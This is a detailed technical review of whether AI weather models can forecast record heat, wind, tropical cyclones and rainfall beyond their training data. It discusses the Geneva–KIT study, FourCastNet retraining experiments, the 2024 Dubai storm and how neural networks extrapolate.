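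The density definition sensibly counts ordinary days as inside the training data, because the archive contains many similar days. It also sets no sharp boundary at the old record. A temperature 0.1 °C below the record is almost as rare as one 0.1 °C above it, so if sparse data cause the errors, the errors should start growing before the record and continue smoothly past it. The study's charts of error against record margin begin at the old record, so they cannot show whether this happens.

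Many records lie only slightly outside the range of the training data. On its coarser grid, *Beyond the record* counted 5,129 heat records on land in 2022, each a value for one grid cell at one time. It measured how far each one exceeded the old record, in standard deviations of the past monthly maxima at the same place. Only 1,772, about a third, exceeded the old record by more than half a standard deviation, 610 by more than one, and 28 by more than two.

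The density of training data is hard to measure because it depends on the choice of variables, region and measure of distance. If the region is the whole globe, no two days are much alike, even though the weather over Peru hardly matters for tomorrow's temperature in Siberia. Zhang and colleagues did not measure density. Unless the measure is fixed in advance, almost any failure can afterwards be attributed to sparse data.

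### An unusual start or an unusual outcome

A forecast starts from one state of the atmosphere and predicts another, and either can be unusual. The study's methods section defines extrapolation by the input, but the researchers selected events by the outcome. For a two-day forecast, the input is the weather two days before the record, which may contain nothing outside the range of the training data near the grid cell where the record was set.

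The researchers' earlier conference poster from June 2025, *Numerical Models Still Outperform AI models in Forecasting Record-breaking Events* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), defined extrapolation more broadly, as the case in which "the observation, input, or forecast data" go beyond the training record. This definition covers every event in the set, but it combines situations that pose different problems for a network.

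An unfamiliar input is the usual problem in machine learning, because the network must apply what it learned to conditions for which it had no examples. But an unfamiliar outcome can occur without an unfamiliar input. GraphCast, for example, predicts six-hour changes. Suppose the old record is 39 °C. A dawn temperature of 29 °C and a six-hour rise of 11 °C may each have occurred before, though never on the same day. Together they give 40 °C. Although the combination is new, as it is for most weather, the network has neither received nor computed a number outside the range of its training data.

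A record can also be an unlikely result of its starting state. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of London on 19 July 2022, when the temperature was higher than every member of the European Centre's ensemble had forecast three and a half days earlier. That ensemble is physics-based and has no training range, so it must have missed the temperature for another reason.

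The inputs are sometimes extreme too. Heatwaves last for days, so forecasts for the later days can start from conditions that have already broken records. This is more likely at short lead times, where HRES had its largest advantage, which is consistent with the AI models struggling with unfamiliar inputs. But the choice of reference data also matters most at short lead times, so the pattern is not conclusive.

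A more direct test would select forecasts that start from record conditions, whatever happened afterwards. If unfamiliar inputs cause the errors, AI models should also make larger errors when forecasting the end of a record heatwave, even though the weather that follows is ordinary. The Geneva–KIT record set leaves those cases out.

The 2021 heatwave in western North America provides a small piece of evidence against the extrapolation explanation. Pasche and colleagues found that GraphCast and Pangu-Weather outperformed HRES near three cities as the heat subsided, and the shorter-range forecasts for those days must have started during the unprecedented heat. This is only one event, but the same comparison could be made for many others.

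### Familiar records and unfamiliar ordinary days

A warm day at the end of February can beat every earlier February value and still be normal for the middle of March. The AI models trained on all months together, so their training data included that temperature in that grid cell many times. Its combination with a low sun, snow on the ground or cold soil may be new.

The study's main count of 162,751 heat records overstates how much unfamiliar heat the models faced. The study also ran a check with a 31-day running window, which had a 70 per cent overlap with the monthly records. If that figure applies to heat alone, about 63,000 events, or 39 per cent of the main set, were heat records by both definitions. In the rest, the cell would have been at least as hot within 15 days of the same calendar date at some point in 1979–2017. HRES also performed best on the stricter running-window set, so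 the ranking does not depend on these cases.

The opposite error is harder to count. A temperature of 33 °C may be common in July under high pressure and light winds, but on another day it might come from dry air descending from the mountains in an unusual direction during an otherwise cool spell. That day counts as ordinary weather because it breaks no record, even though the network may have trained on few examples of such a circulation. *Beyond the record* makes this point and adds that a local record may resemble conditions a globally trained model has seen elsewhere.

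Records are an imperfect stand-in for unfamiliar weather. Random misclassification would usually make a real difference between familiar and unfamiliar weather look smaller, so it is not a reason to doubt that HRES did better on the records. But the records may have been hard for the AI models for reasons other than unfamiliarity, since records are also rare, intense and often difficult to predict.

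### Which records the models had not seen

The methods section of the study gives the training years of each model version, which show how far the test events were really new:

| Forecasts | Training data | Year tested | Were the records new to the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather | ERA5, 1979–2017 | 2018 and 2020 | Yes |
| FuXi | ERA5, 1979–2017 | 2020 | Yes |
| GraphCast, version for 2018 | ERA5, 1979–2017 | 2018 | Yes |
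| GraphCast, version for 2020 | ERA5, 1979–2019 | 2020 | Mostly, but 2018 or 2019 may have been as extreme |
| Operational Pangu-Weather | No further training | 2020 | Yes |
| Operational GraphCast | Further training on HRES-fc0, 2016–2021 | 2020 | No |

In most of these comparisons, the weather was outside the training data as the study defines it. HRES beat Pangu-Weather, FuXi and the 2018 version of GraphCast on values more extreme than any in those models' training data for the same place and month.

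For the 2020 version of GraphCast, Zhang and colleagues do not report how many records had already been matched in 2018 or 2019. Any benefit from this overlap was small, since GraphCast identified heat records hardly better than the other two AI models. *Beyond the record* removed the overlap by repeating the 2020 comparison with records from 1979–2019. With ERA5 as the truth for all models, HRES still predicted the intensity of wind records more accurately. Its two-day forecasts had an error of 1.35 metres per second, against 1.59 for GraphCast. For temperature, the ranking depended on the reference data.

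The operational GraphCast was further trained on HRES-fc0 data that included the test year. The study identified the records for this test from the same data, so by the study's definition the model was not extrapolating on any of them. It still did worse than HRES, and Zhang and colleagues describe the bias in the operational forecasts as fully consistent with their main result. A shortfall that grows with the margin by which a record is broken is therefore not a reliable sign that a model has left its training range.

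A defender of the explanation could reply that a network does not necessarily learn what it has seen. Heat records made up about 0.1 per cent of the land temperatures at the scored times, in one of six years of additional training. Training to reduce the average squared error over all weather would change the network little for so few cases. This reply is reasonable, but it changes the explanation to one in which extremes are too sparse in the data, which is the density definition. The explanation would then no longer need a cap at the highest value seen.

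In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later tested forecasts of the records of 2022, a year that was new to all the models. Zhang is also the first author of the Geneva–KIT study. They compared HRES with the operational versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora, a newer AI model from Microsoft. The baseline was again 1979–2017, and HRES again generally had the smallest errors on the records that occurred.

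The operational GraphCast forecast observed records less accurately than HRES both in 2020, a year it had trained on, and in a year it had not. If having seen the events were decisive, the gap should have been clearly smaller in 2020. Neither paper compares the gaps in the two years, although the forecasts needed to do so already exist.

The 2022 results also contain a hint that exposure helps. The table shows the share of records that each model failed to forecast, at lead times from one to ten days combined:

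| Model | Heat records missed | Cold records missed | Wind records missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 49% | 62% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 70% | 91% |
| Aurora | 73% | 65% | 90% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 94% | 96% |

HRES missed the fewest records, though it also forecast about 50 per cent more heat records than occurred. Pangu-Weather, the only one of the three AI models whose training data ended in 2017, missed the most. GraphCast and Aurora had trained on later years, which included values beyond the 1979–2017 records. But Pangu-Weather was generally the weakest on ordinary weather as well, so its misses may have little to do with its training years. Biegert and colleagues think the later training data is unlikely to have affected their conclusions much. To separate the effect of the training years from that of a model's general skill, researchers would have to train the same network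 with and without the years that contain the records.

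## Events unprecedented in one region but seen in another

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues retrained one AI model with and without strong tropical cyclones in its training data. The model trained without any strong cyclones could not forecast the strongest ones. When the researchers removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model still forecast many of those in that basin, apparently because it had learned from cyclones in other basins. Many of the Geneva–KIT records may also have had precedents elsewhere in the training data.

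### Extrapolation and translocation

Climate scientists call an extreme event a gray swan if it is physically possible but so rare that the historical record contains no example of it. For an AI weather model, the relevant record is its training data. A gray swan can be regional, if nothing of its kind has been as strong in that part of the world, or global, if nothing of its kind has been as strong anywhere.

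A later study by several of the same researchers, *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025), examines the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. It distinguishes two ways a network could forecast a regional gray swan. In extrapolation, the network learns from weaker events of the same kind in the same area. In translocation, it learns from similar events of equal or greater strength in other regions. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026 as *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*.

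Suppose a region has never had more than 33 mm of rain in 12 hours, and a storm is about to bring 60 mm. To extrapolate, a network would learn from local storms of 10, 20 and 30 mm how rainfall increases with moisture and wind, and continue that relationship up to 60 mm. To translocate, it would instead apply what it learned from 60 mm storms in other regions, which only requires the same relationship to hold in the new place. Even this could fail, because the network can infer the location from inputs such as terrain, and so could learn separate rules for each region.

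The Geneva–KIT study calls both of these extrapolation, because its records are local.

### Retraining a model without strong storms

The cyclone experiment used FourCastNet, one of the models that Pasche and colleagues had tested on the 2021 heatwave. It was the first leading AI weather model that outsiders could train, and training it takes much less computing power than training GraphCast or Pangu-Weather. Sun and colleagues measured a storm's strength by its lowest air pressure at sea level, which falls as the storm gets stronger. Hurricane categories run from 1 to 5 and depend on wind speed, but in ERA5 a pressure of 988 hectopascals (hPa) corresponds roughly to the start of Category 3, and the researchers used 970 hPa as the threshold for Category 5.

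They prepared five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979–2015:

| Training data | What the researchers removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Random removal | A quarter of the data at random, keeping all strong storms | About as good as with the full data |
| No strong storms | Every state with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
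| None in the Western Pacific | The same, for that basin only | Every storm there intensifies, many to well below 970 hPa |
| None in the North Atlantic | The same, for that basin only | Every storm there intensifies, many to well below 970 hPa |

Each training example is a state of the whole globe, so removing a storm also removes the weather everywhere else at that moment. Excluding all the strong storms removed a quarter of the examples. The random-removal set, which has the same size and mix of seasons, controls for this loss.

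The researchers trained 25 networks, five on each dataset, starting from different random parameters. They tested the networks on 20 storms from 2018–2023 whose pressure stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. Each network forecast every storm from 51 slightly different starting states, so the five networks trained on each dataset produced 5,100 forecasts from each of two starting times.

In 2023, for example, Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 140 km/h within 24 hours. Almost all forecasts from the full and random-removal networks showed Lee's pressure falling below 970 hPa, though about a day late. The networks trained without strong storms forecast that Lee would first weaken and then slowly strengthen again. Their five-day forecasts kept its pressure above 980 hPa throughout and so gave no warning of a Category 5 storm.

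The other storms followed the same pattern. Some forecasts started a day before the storm deepened past 988 hPa, when conditions were still within the range of the reduced training data. The networks trained without strong storms showed some skill on the first day, but their storms almost stopped intensifying near the threshold. When forecasts started a day after the storm had passed 988 hPa, the same networks predicted that it would weaken. The Geneva–KIT records could not isolate this effect of starting from an unfamiliar state. A few forecasts did reach 970 hPa, but only because the calculation was becoming unstable and about to break down.

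This is the most direct evidence so far for a soft cap. The networks extrapolated, but not far enough. The typical forecast reached a pressure about 8 hPa lower than that of the strongest tropical storm in the reduced training data, while the real storms reached pressures at least 18 hPa lower.

The FourCastNet experiment is also stronger causal evidence than a comparison of finished models. HRES and GraphCast differ in resolution, starting data and almost everything about how they work, so a gap between them could have many causes. The 25 FourCastNet networks shared one design and training procedure and forecast the same storms from the same starting states, so they differed only in their training data. The smaller amount of data cannot explain the failure, because the random-removal networks did about as well as the full ones.

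Messori and colleagues describe a much simpler test of the same kind that Scher and Messori ran in 2019 on the Lorenz-63 equations, a chaotic system with three variables. A network trained on all of the system's behaviour reproduced it almost perfectly, but when part of that behaviour was left out of the training data, the network did very badly on that part.

Standard tests did not reveal the problem in FourCastNet. The networks trained without strong storms matched the others on global weather, storm tracks, and Category 1 and 2 storms. An AI model can therefore do well on these tests and still be unable to forecast a global gray swan, which must be true for the Geneva–KIT explanation to hold.

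### What counts as a similar event

The training data for the networks without strong tropical storms still included many pressures below 988 hPa, because low-pressure systems outside the tropics often reach such values. These examples did not help the networks forecast strong tropical storms.

Sun and colleagues attribute this to the different physics of the two kinds of storm. Tropical cyclones get their energy from rising moist air and the heat released as its vapour condenses, and their winds strengthen markedly as the pressure falls. Storms outside the tropics draw mainly on temperature contrasts between air masses, and can have very low pressure with light winds. FourCastNet processes 20 variables together, so a pressure of 975 hPa appears with different values of the other variables in each kind of storm.

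An event elsewhere in the global archive that reached the same temperature or pressure is therefore a useful precedent only if it developed in a similar way.

The one-basin experiments meet this condition, since tropical cyclones work in much the same way in the Pacific and the Atlantic. Networks trained without strong Western Pacific storms still forecast that all 13 test storms there would intensify. Translocation clearly helped, but these networks matched the full networks on only 3 of the storms. The researchers suggest that the remaining gap may come from having fewer strong storms in the training data overall.

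The researchers also checked whether the forecasts satisfied a basic law of tropical cyclones. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the inward force from the pressure difference should roughly balance the outward centrifugal and Coriolis forces on the circling air. Storms in ERA5 satisfy this balance. FourCastNet's storms did not satisfy it within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not the network had trained on strong storms. The networks trained on strong storms therefore forecast Category 5 storms fairly well without having learned this law. The researchers conclude that the other networks failed mainly because they lacked examples of comparable strength.

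### How far the cyclone result extends

Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to have the same limitation, because these models learn in the same way. However, the team retrained only FourCastNet and tested only tropical cyclones, and they say other extremes may be easier to learn from weaker examples. Heat is plausibly one of these, because it varies more smoothly across a region than pressure does near the centre of a cyclone, and because mild and severe heatwaves involve the same warm air currents and sinking air.

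The experiment also required a large jump, because the researchers removed all storms of Category 3 and above from the training data and then tested the networks on Category 5. Most heat records, by contrast, exceed the previous record by only a small margin. The networks did predict storms somewhat stronger than any tropical storm in their reduced data, so the result does not rule out successful forecasts of events just outside the training range.

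Neural networks can, however, produce events beyond those they trained on. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) withheld from training the 96 storm periods with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. StormGen, a generative rainfall model, then produced 32 versions of each withheld storm from its initial rainfall, and many fell well inside the excluded range of duration and intensity.

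But StormGen was also instructed to produce a storm from the extreme category, which was defined using its training data. A weather model gets no such instruction and must predict from the state of the atmosphere whether an extreme is coming. StormGen shows that a network can generate unseen extremes, which is easier than forecasting when one will happen.

### The Dubai storm of April 2024

On 16 April 2024, the United Arab Emirates had its heaviest rain on record. *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier) reports 259.5 mm in 24 hours at the wettest station and 144 mm at Dubai Airport, about a year and a half's worth of rain. ERA5 gives lower figures because it averages over larger areas. For a 100 by 100 km box around Dubai, ERA5's peak was 60 mm in 12 hours, compared with a previous high of 33 mm in the AI models' training data.

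Sun and colleagues examined forecasts from GraphCast, FuXi and AIFS, the European Centre's AI model. Five days ahead, all three predicted the timing to within 12 hours. GraphCast and AIFS forecast peaks of more than 50 mm, and their totals for the whole storm were only about 10 and 15 per cent too low, respectively. Even eight days ahead, GraphCast forecast over 40 mm. The models could not have forecast these amounts if their output were capped at the local record.

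FuXi's five-day forecast peaked at only about 25 mm, below the old maximum, while its one-day forecast reached 44 mm. Its training range was no wider at one day than at five, so an inability to extrapolate beyond that range doesn't explain the difference.

The European Centre's physics-based model, HRES, also forecast the storm quite accurately. The case shows that AI models can forecast a local record, but not whether they do so better than HRES, because the researchers did not compare them.

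During the storm, the humidity and the southerly wind about 1.5 km above the ground were both unusually high for Dubai but within their past ranges. Together, they carried more moisture northward than any earlier weather in the training data for that area.

The Dubai storm was a gray swan for its region but not for storms of its type, because such combinations had occurred elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. The researchers tracked low-pressure systems between 20°N and 50°N from November to April, excluding those close to tropical cyclones. They found many that brought more than 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, and the strongest brought 126 mm.

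### Evidence that GraphCast learned from other regions

Similar storms make translocation possible, but their existence doesn't show that GraphCast used them. Retraining GraphCast from scratch without these storms would have been too expensive, so Sun and colleagues tried two cheaper methods.

One measures the effective receptive field, the part of the input that influences the forecast at a given place. If P is the forecast rainfall at Dubai and X is one of the input values, the researchers calculate

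∂P/∂X, the change in P for a very small change in X,

for every input point on the globe. For a single six-hour step, GraphCast relied mostly on inputs near Dubai but also responded to conditions around the world. AIFS responded to a broad band at similar latitudes.

Some of these connections are too long to be physical. In six hours, sound travels about 6,500 km and the fastest jet-stream winds travel about 2,150 km, but the influential areas stretched from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific. The researchers suggest that drawing on such wide areas could help a network learn from distant storms.

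A wide receptive field is weak evidence for translocation, because it shows which parts of today's weather affect today's forecast, while translocation depends on which past storms shaped the network's parameters during training. GraphCast uses the same parameters across regions, so a storm in Florida could improve its forecasts for Dubai even if no forecast for Dubai used data from Florida. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a wide receptive field does not guarantee translocation and mention shared parameters as another possible way for it to happen.

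In their other test, they gave GraphCast further training on data from 2008–2017 but capped rainfall at 30 mm per 12 hours in similar storms everywhere except a small area around Dubai. The model's peak forecast for the 2024 storm fell from over 50 mm to slightly above 30 mm, which suggests it had also learned about heavy rain in Dubai from storms elsewhere.

The damage was specific to rainfall in this type of storm. The altered model still forecast the wind and pressure patterns over Arabia correctly, and its global scores hardly changed across 72 test dates in 2024. Its rainfall forecasts for the tropics, where the researchers had altered nothing, also stayed about the same. This is good evidence that rainfall amounts in distant storms affect GraphCast's forecasts for Dubai.

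The rainfall-capping experiment is less conclusive about extrapolation. In the cyclone experiment, the researchers removed the strong storms from the training data. Here they kept the storms but capped their rainfall, which taught GraphCast that even very moist storms bring no more than 30 mm. Even a model that could extrapolate well from weaker storms would have lowered its forecast after such training. The experiment shows that GraphCast applies what it learns in one region to others, but it doesn't show what GraphCast would have forecast without any strong storms to learn from.

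The capped version also had extra training that the original GraphCast did not. Giving another version the same extra training on unaltered rainfall would show how much of the drop the cap caused. Global scores barely changed, so the extra training alone probably did not cause most of the drop.

### Rarity and smoothing as separate causes

Sun and colleagues also tested for extrapolation using the five wettest storms of the same type in 2020–2023. Each brought roughly 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours, less than the 126 mm maximum in the training data, so GraphCast could have forecast them without exceeding its global range. But its five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm. For a storm over Florida in December 2023, it forecast about 60 mm instead of 90 mm.

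Part of this shortfall may come from selecting the storms by their outcome, but GraphCast also forecast too little very heavy rain overall in April 2024. The 60 mm at Dubai was about as much as GraphCast forecast for the strongest of these storms, which may be why it did well there.

The researchers attribute these errors to two problems that can occur even when the training data contain equally strong events. One is data imbalance, in which extreme storms are too rare to influence training much. A gray swan is the limiting case of this imbalance, because the training data contain no examples of it.

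The other is spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn broad patterns more easily than fine detail. Rain forecasts are especially vulnerable because the heaviest rain often covers small areas. Chaos adds to the problem because small features become unpredictable sooner than large ones. The way developers score the network during training also contributes.

Suppose that 60 mm of rain falls in one grid cell and none in the next. The table gives the total squared error of three forecasts:

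| Forecast for the wet cell | Forecast for the dry cell | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 60 mm | 7,200 |
| 0 mm | 0 mm | 3,600 |
| 30 mm | 30 mm | 1,800 |

A forecast that puts the right amount of rain in the wrong cell gets the worst score because it is wrong in both places, which meteorologists call the double penalty. The forecast that spreads the rain over both cells scores best, even though it halves the peak. This happens no matter how many 60 mm storms the training data contain.

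FuXi's developers tuned it for low errors at long lead times, which encourages smoothing. Its rainfall maps lose much more detail than GraphCast's as the forecast goes on, and by day ten even the broad features are too weak. For Dubai, FuXi's one-day forecast exceeded the old local maximum, so the researchers attribute most of the shortfall in its five-day forecast to smoothing.

Some independent evidence supports this. Messori and colleagues report that FuXi-Extreme, which adds fine detail to FuXi's output, forecast extreme rain, wind and temperature better than both FuXi and HRES in global tests, but forecast the intensity of tropical cyclones less accurately than HRES.

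Data imbalance and smoothing need different remedies. Giving extreme cases more weight in training can help with rare events, and using models that generate several sharp outcomes can reduce smoothing. Simulated storms might provide examples of events that have never happened, which neither of these remedies does.

More recently, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that AI models forecast large-scale weather so well partly because their training data, ERA5, leave out small, fast processes whose errors would otherwise grow quickly. Pangu-Weather's 24-hour network, which skips over the fastest changes, stayed skilful for 9.3 days, while its one-hour network, run on its own, stayed skilful for only 2.0 days. The researchers ask whether the same missing processes also make gray swans hard to forecast, but they did not test this. If the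 missing processes do have this effect, a longer archive at the same resolution would help less than one might expect.

### Which Geneva–KIT records had precedents elsewhere

These results raise a difficulty for the Geneva–KIT explanation, because most of the record temperatures and winds must have occurred elsewhere in the training data. A valley in Norway might reach 34 °C for the first time, for example, but that temperature is common in Spain. FourCastNet and many similar models scale each variable by its worldwide average and spread, so 34 °C is not an unusual input value.

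However, the cyclone experiment showed that a network needs more than examples of the same value from another region. The Norwegian valley may be hot because high pressure has persisted, sinking air has warmed and the soil has dried out. Heatwaves in many other regions develop the same way, and a network could learn from them. It might still get the temperature wrong if the last few degrees depended on local terrain, soil or snow. No one has run an equivalent of the one-basin experiment for heat, so it is unknown how well such knowledge transfers.

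Precedents should be scarcest for record heat in the world's hottest deserts, because the model has few hotter places to learn from. They should also be scarcest for heatwaves or storms that are the strongest of their type anywhere, even if their temperatures or wind speeds are common in other settings. For these events, the model would have to extrapolate in the stricter sense of Sun and colleagues.

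If the errors came mainly from temperatures not seen anywhere in training, the AI models should have done worst on records with such temperatures and much better on the rest. But GraphCast underestimated heat records from the tropics to the far north. Either the models are poor at applying what they learned about surface temperature in one region to another (translocation), or much of the underestimation has another cause.

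Partial translocation would also fit the Geneva–KIT results. FourCastNet trained without local examples still forecast strong Pacific storms, but usually less well than when trained with them. If heat behaves similarly, GraphCast would forecast some local records and make others too weak, as the Geneva–KIT study found. The range of local training data would then matter, as the study argues, but the study would be wrong to treat the limit of that range as the point where forecasts fail.

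Smoothing could explain part of the pattern too. Wind varies over shorter distances than temperature, so smoothing should weaken wind forecasts more, and the AI models did trail HRES most on wind records.

Two cases in the review by Messori and colleagues suggest that AI models have more trouble with unusual weather behaviour than with high values alone. A version of FuXi for longer forecasts predicted cold spells in Eurasia three to four weeks ahead, but did less well when its training data contained few similar circulation patterns. AI models may have predicted the timing of the December 2022 High Plains cold front well because they had learned how fast fronts usually move. In the study of that front, this explanation is only speculation, but the same reliance on typical fronts could explain why the models missed its extreme sharpness.

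Researchers could test the extrapolation explanation on the existing Geneva–KIT records by searching the whole training archive for events that developed similarly and were at least as strong. If the explanation is right, the AI models' disadvantage should be much larger for records where the search finds no match. Researchers would need to define similarity before looking at the errors. For Dubai, the type of storm, the season and the amount of rain were enough, but a heatwave would also require measures of the high-pressure system and soil dryness.

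Retraining the networks would give a firmer answer. Researchers could remove severe heatwaves from the training data for one continent, then for all continents, and test the networks on the same later events. As before, a control would remove data at random. Training one FourCastNet network took about seven days on four graphics processors, so the 25 networks of the cyclone experiment needed roughly 700 processor-days. A large research group could easily run a comparable experiment on heat, though repeating it with GraphCast would take far more computing.

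## How neural networks behave outside their training range

In the cyclone experiment, FourCastNet could not forecast storms much stronger than those in its training data. The Geneva–KIT explanation relies on the broader claim that neural networks in general do not generalize reliably beyond their training data. Machine-learning theory supports that claim. It gives much less support to the idea that forecasts have a ceiling near the old record, because networks can fail outside their training range in several ways, and most of these failures do not produce such a ceiling.

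### Why data cannot settle what lies beyond them

Take five points from the curve y = x³, at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The outcomes are −8, −1, 0, 1 and 8. Someone who has only these points cannot work out the value at x = 3, because for any number c the curve

y = x³ + c(x + 2)(x + 1)x(x − 1)(x − 2)

also passes through all five. The added term is zero at each point but equals 120c at x = 3. The value there is 27 if c = 0, 39 if c = 0.1 and 3 if c = −0.2. More points between −2 and 2 would rule out these particular rivals, but no number of them would rule out a curve that follows x³ as far as 2 and then goes flat.

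Every extrapolation therefore rests on an assumption about how the curve continues. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) explain in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* that regions without data provide no information, so any statistical guarantee there needs further assumptions. Neural networks are built on almost no assumptions about the process behind the data. This makes them very good at fitting complicated relationships within the training range but leaves their behaviour outside it largely arbitrary. This is the statistical reasoning behind the second premise of the Geneva–KIT study, of which Engelke is the senior author.

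Modelers sometimes choose to hold predictions constant beyond the largest training observation. Buriticá and Engelke (2024) note in *Progression* that models of insurance losses and fire risk often do this. Their method instead assumes that the relationship between predictor and response becomes nearly linear at the edge of the data, once both variables are on a suitable common scale. They also warn that flexible methods may already struggle close to the edge, where there are few observations.

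Another approach is to give a range of possible values. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (Pfister and Bühlmann, 2024) derives upper and lower bounds that coincide inside the training range and separate outside it. For example, one can get such bounds by assuming that the slope stays within the limits observed in training. The slope of x³ runs from 0 to 12 between x = −2 and x = 2, so under this assumption the value at x = 3 should lie between 8 and 20. The true value is 27. The assumption fails because the curve keeps getting steeper outside the training range, which the training data could not have revealed.

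### Three models of one curve

Different models continue the same five points in different ways:

| Model | What it does beyond x = 2 | Prediction at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Regression tree | Repeats the last outcome | 8 |
| Straight line fitted by least squares, y = 3.4x | Continues the line | 10.2 |
| Small ReLU network | Continues its last segment, with a slope of 7 | 15 |
| True curve, y = x³ | Gets steeper | 27 |

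A regression tree divides the range of x into intervals and predicts the average outcome in each. Here each interval contains one point, and the last interval has no upper end.

A ReLU network is built from units that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Writing r(z) for the larger of z and 0, three such units are enough to fit all five points:

y = −8 + 7r(x + 2) − 6r(x + 1) + 6r(x − 1).

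This formula joins the points with straight lines. Each unit adds a bend where it switches on, at −2, −1 and 1. No unit switches on or off beyond 1, so the slope stays constant from there.

Below x = −2, all three units are off, so the prediction stays at −8 however far x falls. The network cannot predict anything below its lowest training outcome, although its predictions have no upper limit. Adding the term −7r(−x − 2) would remove the lower limit without changing the fit to any of the five training points, because that term is zero for x ≥ −2. The training data therefore give no basis for choosing between the two networks, even though at x = −3 the original predicts −8 and the modified one predicts −15.

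Only the tree is capped at the training maximum of 8. Shen and Meinshausen (2023) point out in *Engression* that methods built from such trees cannot predict a value outside the range of observed outcomes. The other two models predict values above 8, and they fall short of the true value of 27 only because x³ gets steeper. If the true curve had levelled off after x = 2, both would have predicted values that were too high.

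In their slides, Zhang and colleagues showed a toy problem, taken from Shen and Meinshausen's paper, in which networks behave arbitrarily outside their training data.

The toy problem is a good illustration of how unreliable neural networks are outside their training range, but a poor one of a cap on their predictions. Arbitrary errors have no preferred direction, and networks with different designs should make different ones. However, the errors of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on records mostly go in the same direction and tend to occur on the same events, so they must have a systematic cause that the toy problem does not show.

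### Straight lines, plateaus and a drift towards the average

Outside the training range, networks behave less arbitrarily in practice than the data alone would suggest, because the training procedure favours some ways of extending the learned function over others. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that a ReLU network's predictions approach a straight line along any direction away from the origin. The proof covers two-layer networks in an idealized setting of extremely wide layers and tiny training steps. In experiments with ordinary networks, the predictions became straight almost immediately outside the training data.

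Such a network can therefore extrapolate a linear relationship, but not a quadratic, a cosine or a square root. Even for a linear relationship, the training data must cover all directions. When Xu and colleagues restricted some inputs to positive values or held one constant, errors outside the training range became much larger.

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) compared networks with three kinds of unit on the curve y = x². The training data covered x from −3 to 3, so the highest outcome in training was 9. Beyond that range, the ReLU network continued in a straight line, which gives about 27 at x = 6 instead of 36. A network of GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU common in modern systems, also grew without limit on both sides, but far too slowly. At x = 200 it returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

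The third network used sigmoid units, whose output can never exceed a fixed value. Its predictions levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other, more than twice the highest outcome in its training data. A network's predictions can therefore have an upper limit that is unrelated to that record.

A network's design can also limit its output. Layer normalization is a common operation that rescales the values inside a network to keep their overall size about the same. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved for infinitely wide networks that a single such operation keeps the output bounded, however extreme the input. In their experiments, the outputs of small networks without it continued in straight lines, while the outputs of networks with it soon levelled off, even when the data came from a straight line and levelling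 off was wrong.

This is the theoretical result closest to a built-in cap, and it may well apply to weather models, because Pangu-Weather and FuXi are transformers, which normally include layer normalization. But the proven bound is a worst-case figure that can lie far above anything in the training data, and it is not tied to the old record at each location. The experiments also used a single input, while a weather model combines many inputs at each location. A temperature one degree above the old record would probably change the overall size of the model's internal values very little.

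Networks behave differently when the inputs are images or text. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as rotated digits, noisy photographs and sketches of objects. The predictions tended to drift towards a constant, usually close to the best single prediction one could make without seeing the input. For a network trained on squared error, that prediction is the average outcome in the training data.

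Kang and colleagues traced the drift to a weakening signal inside the network. An unfamiliar input matches the learned patterns poorly, so the signal it produces shrinks from layer to layer. The terms that each layer adds regardless of the input then dominate the output, and in a trained network their combined effect is close to the best constant prediction. The drift did not occur for images altered to mislead a network. The researchers do not yet know in general when it occurs or how strong it is.

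Rocha and colleagues argue that straight-line growth and drift towards a constant occur in different kinds of network. Predictions tend to keep growing in networks with few inputs, no normalization and an unrestricted output, while they tend to level off in networks with many inputs and normalized layers. Weather models share features with both kinds, since they have millions of inputs but predict quantities with no fixed upper limit.

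Rocha and colleagues also conclude more broadly that a model generalizes outside its training data only if its computation has the same structure as the process that produced the data. This is a reasonable condition for exact answers but too strict for useful forecasts, because HRES would not meet it either, since it only approximates the behavior of clouds.

### Unfamiliar inputs or a changed relationship

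New data can differ from training data in two ways. In an input shift, which statisticians call covariate shift, unusual inputs become more common, but the probabilities of outcomes for a given input stay the same. Kang and colleagues studied this case. In the second kind of shift, the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, so a familiar input leads to different outcomes than before.

The laws of physics are the same on a record day as on any other. If a model received the complete state of the air, land and ocean, a record could involve unusual inputs, but the relationship between those inputs and the weather that follows would not be new. Actual models receive only part of that state. Two mornings can have the same temperature, pressure and wind, but if the soil is dry on one of them, the sun's energy heats the air instead of evaporating water, and that afternoon is hotter.

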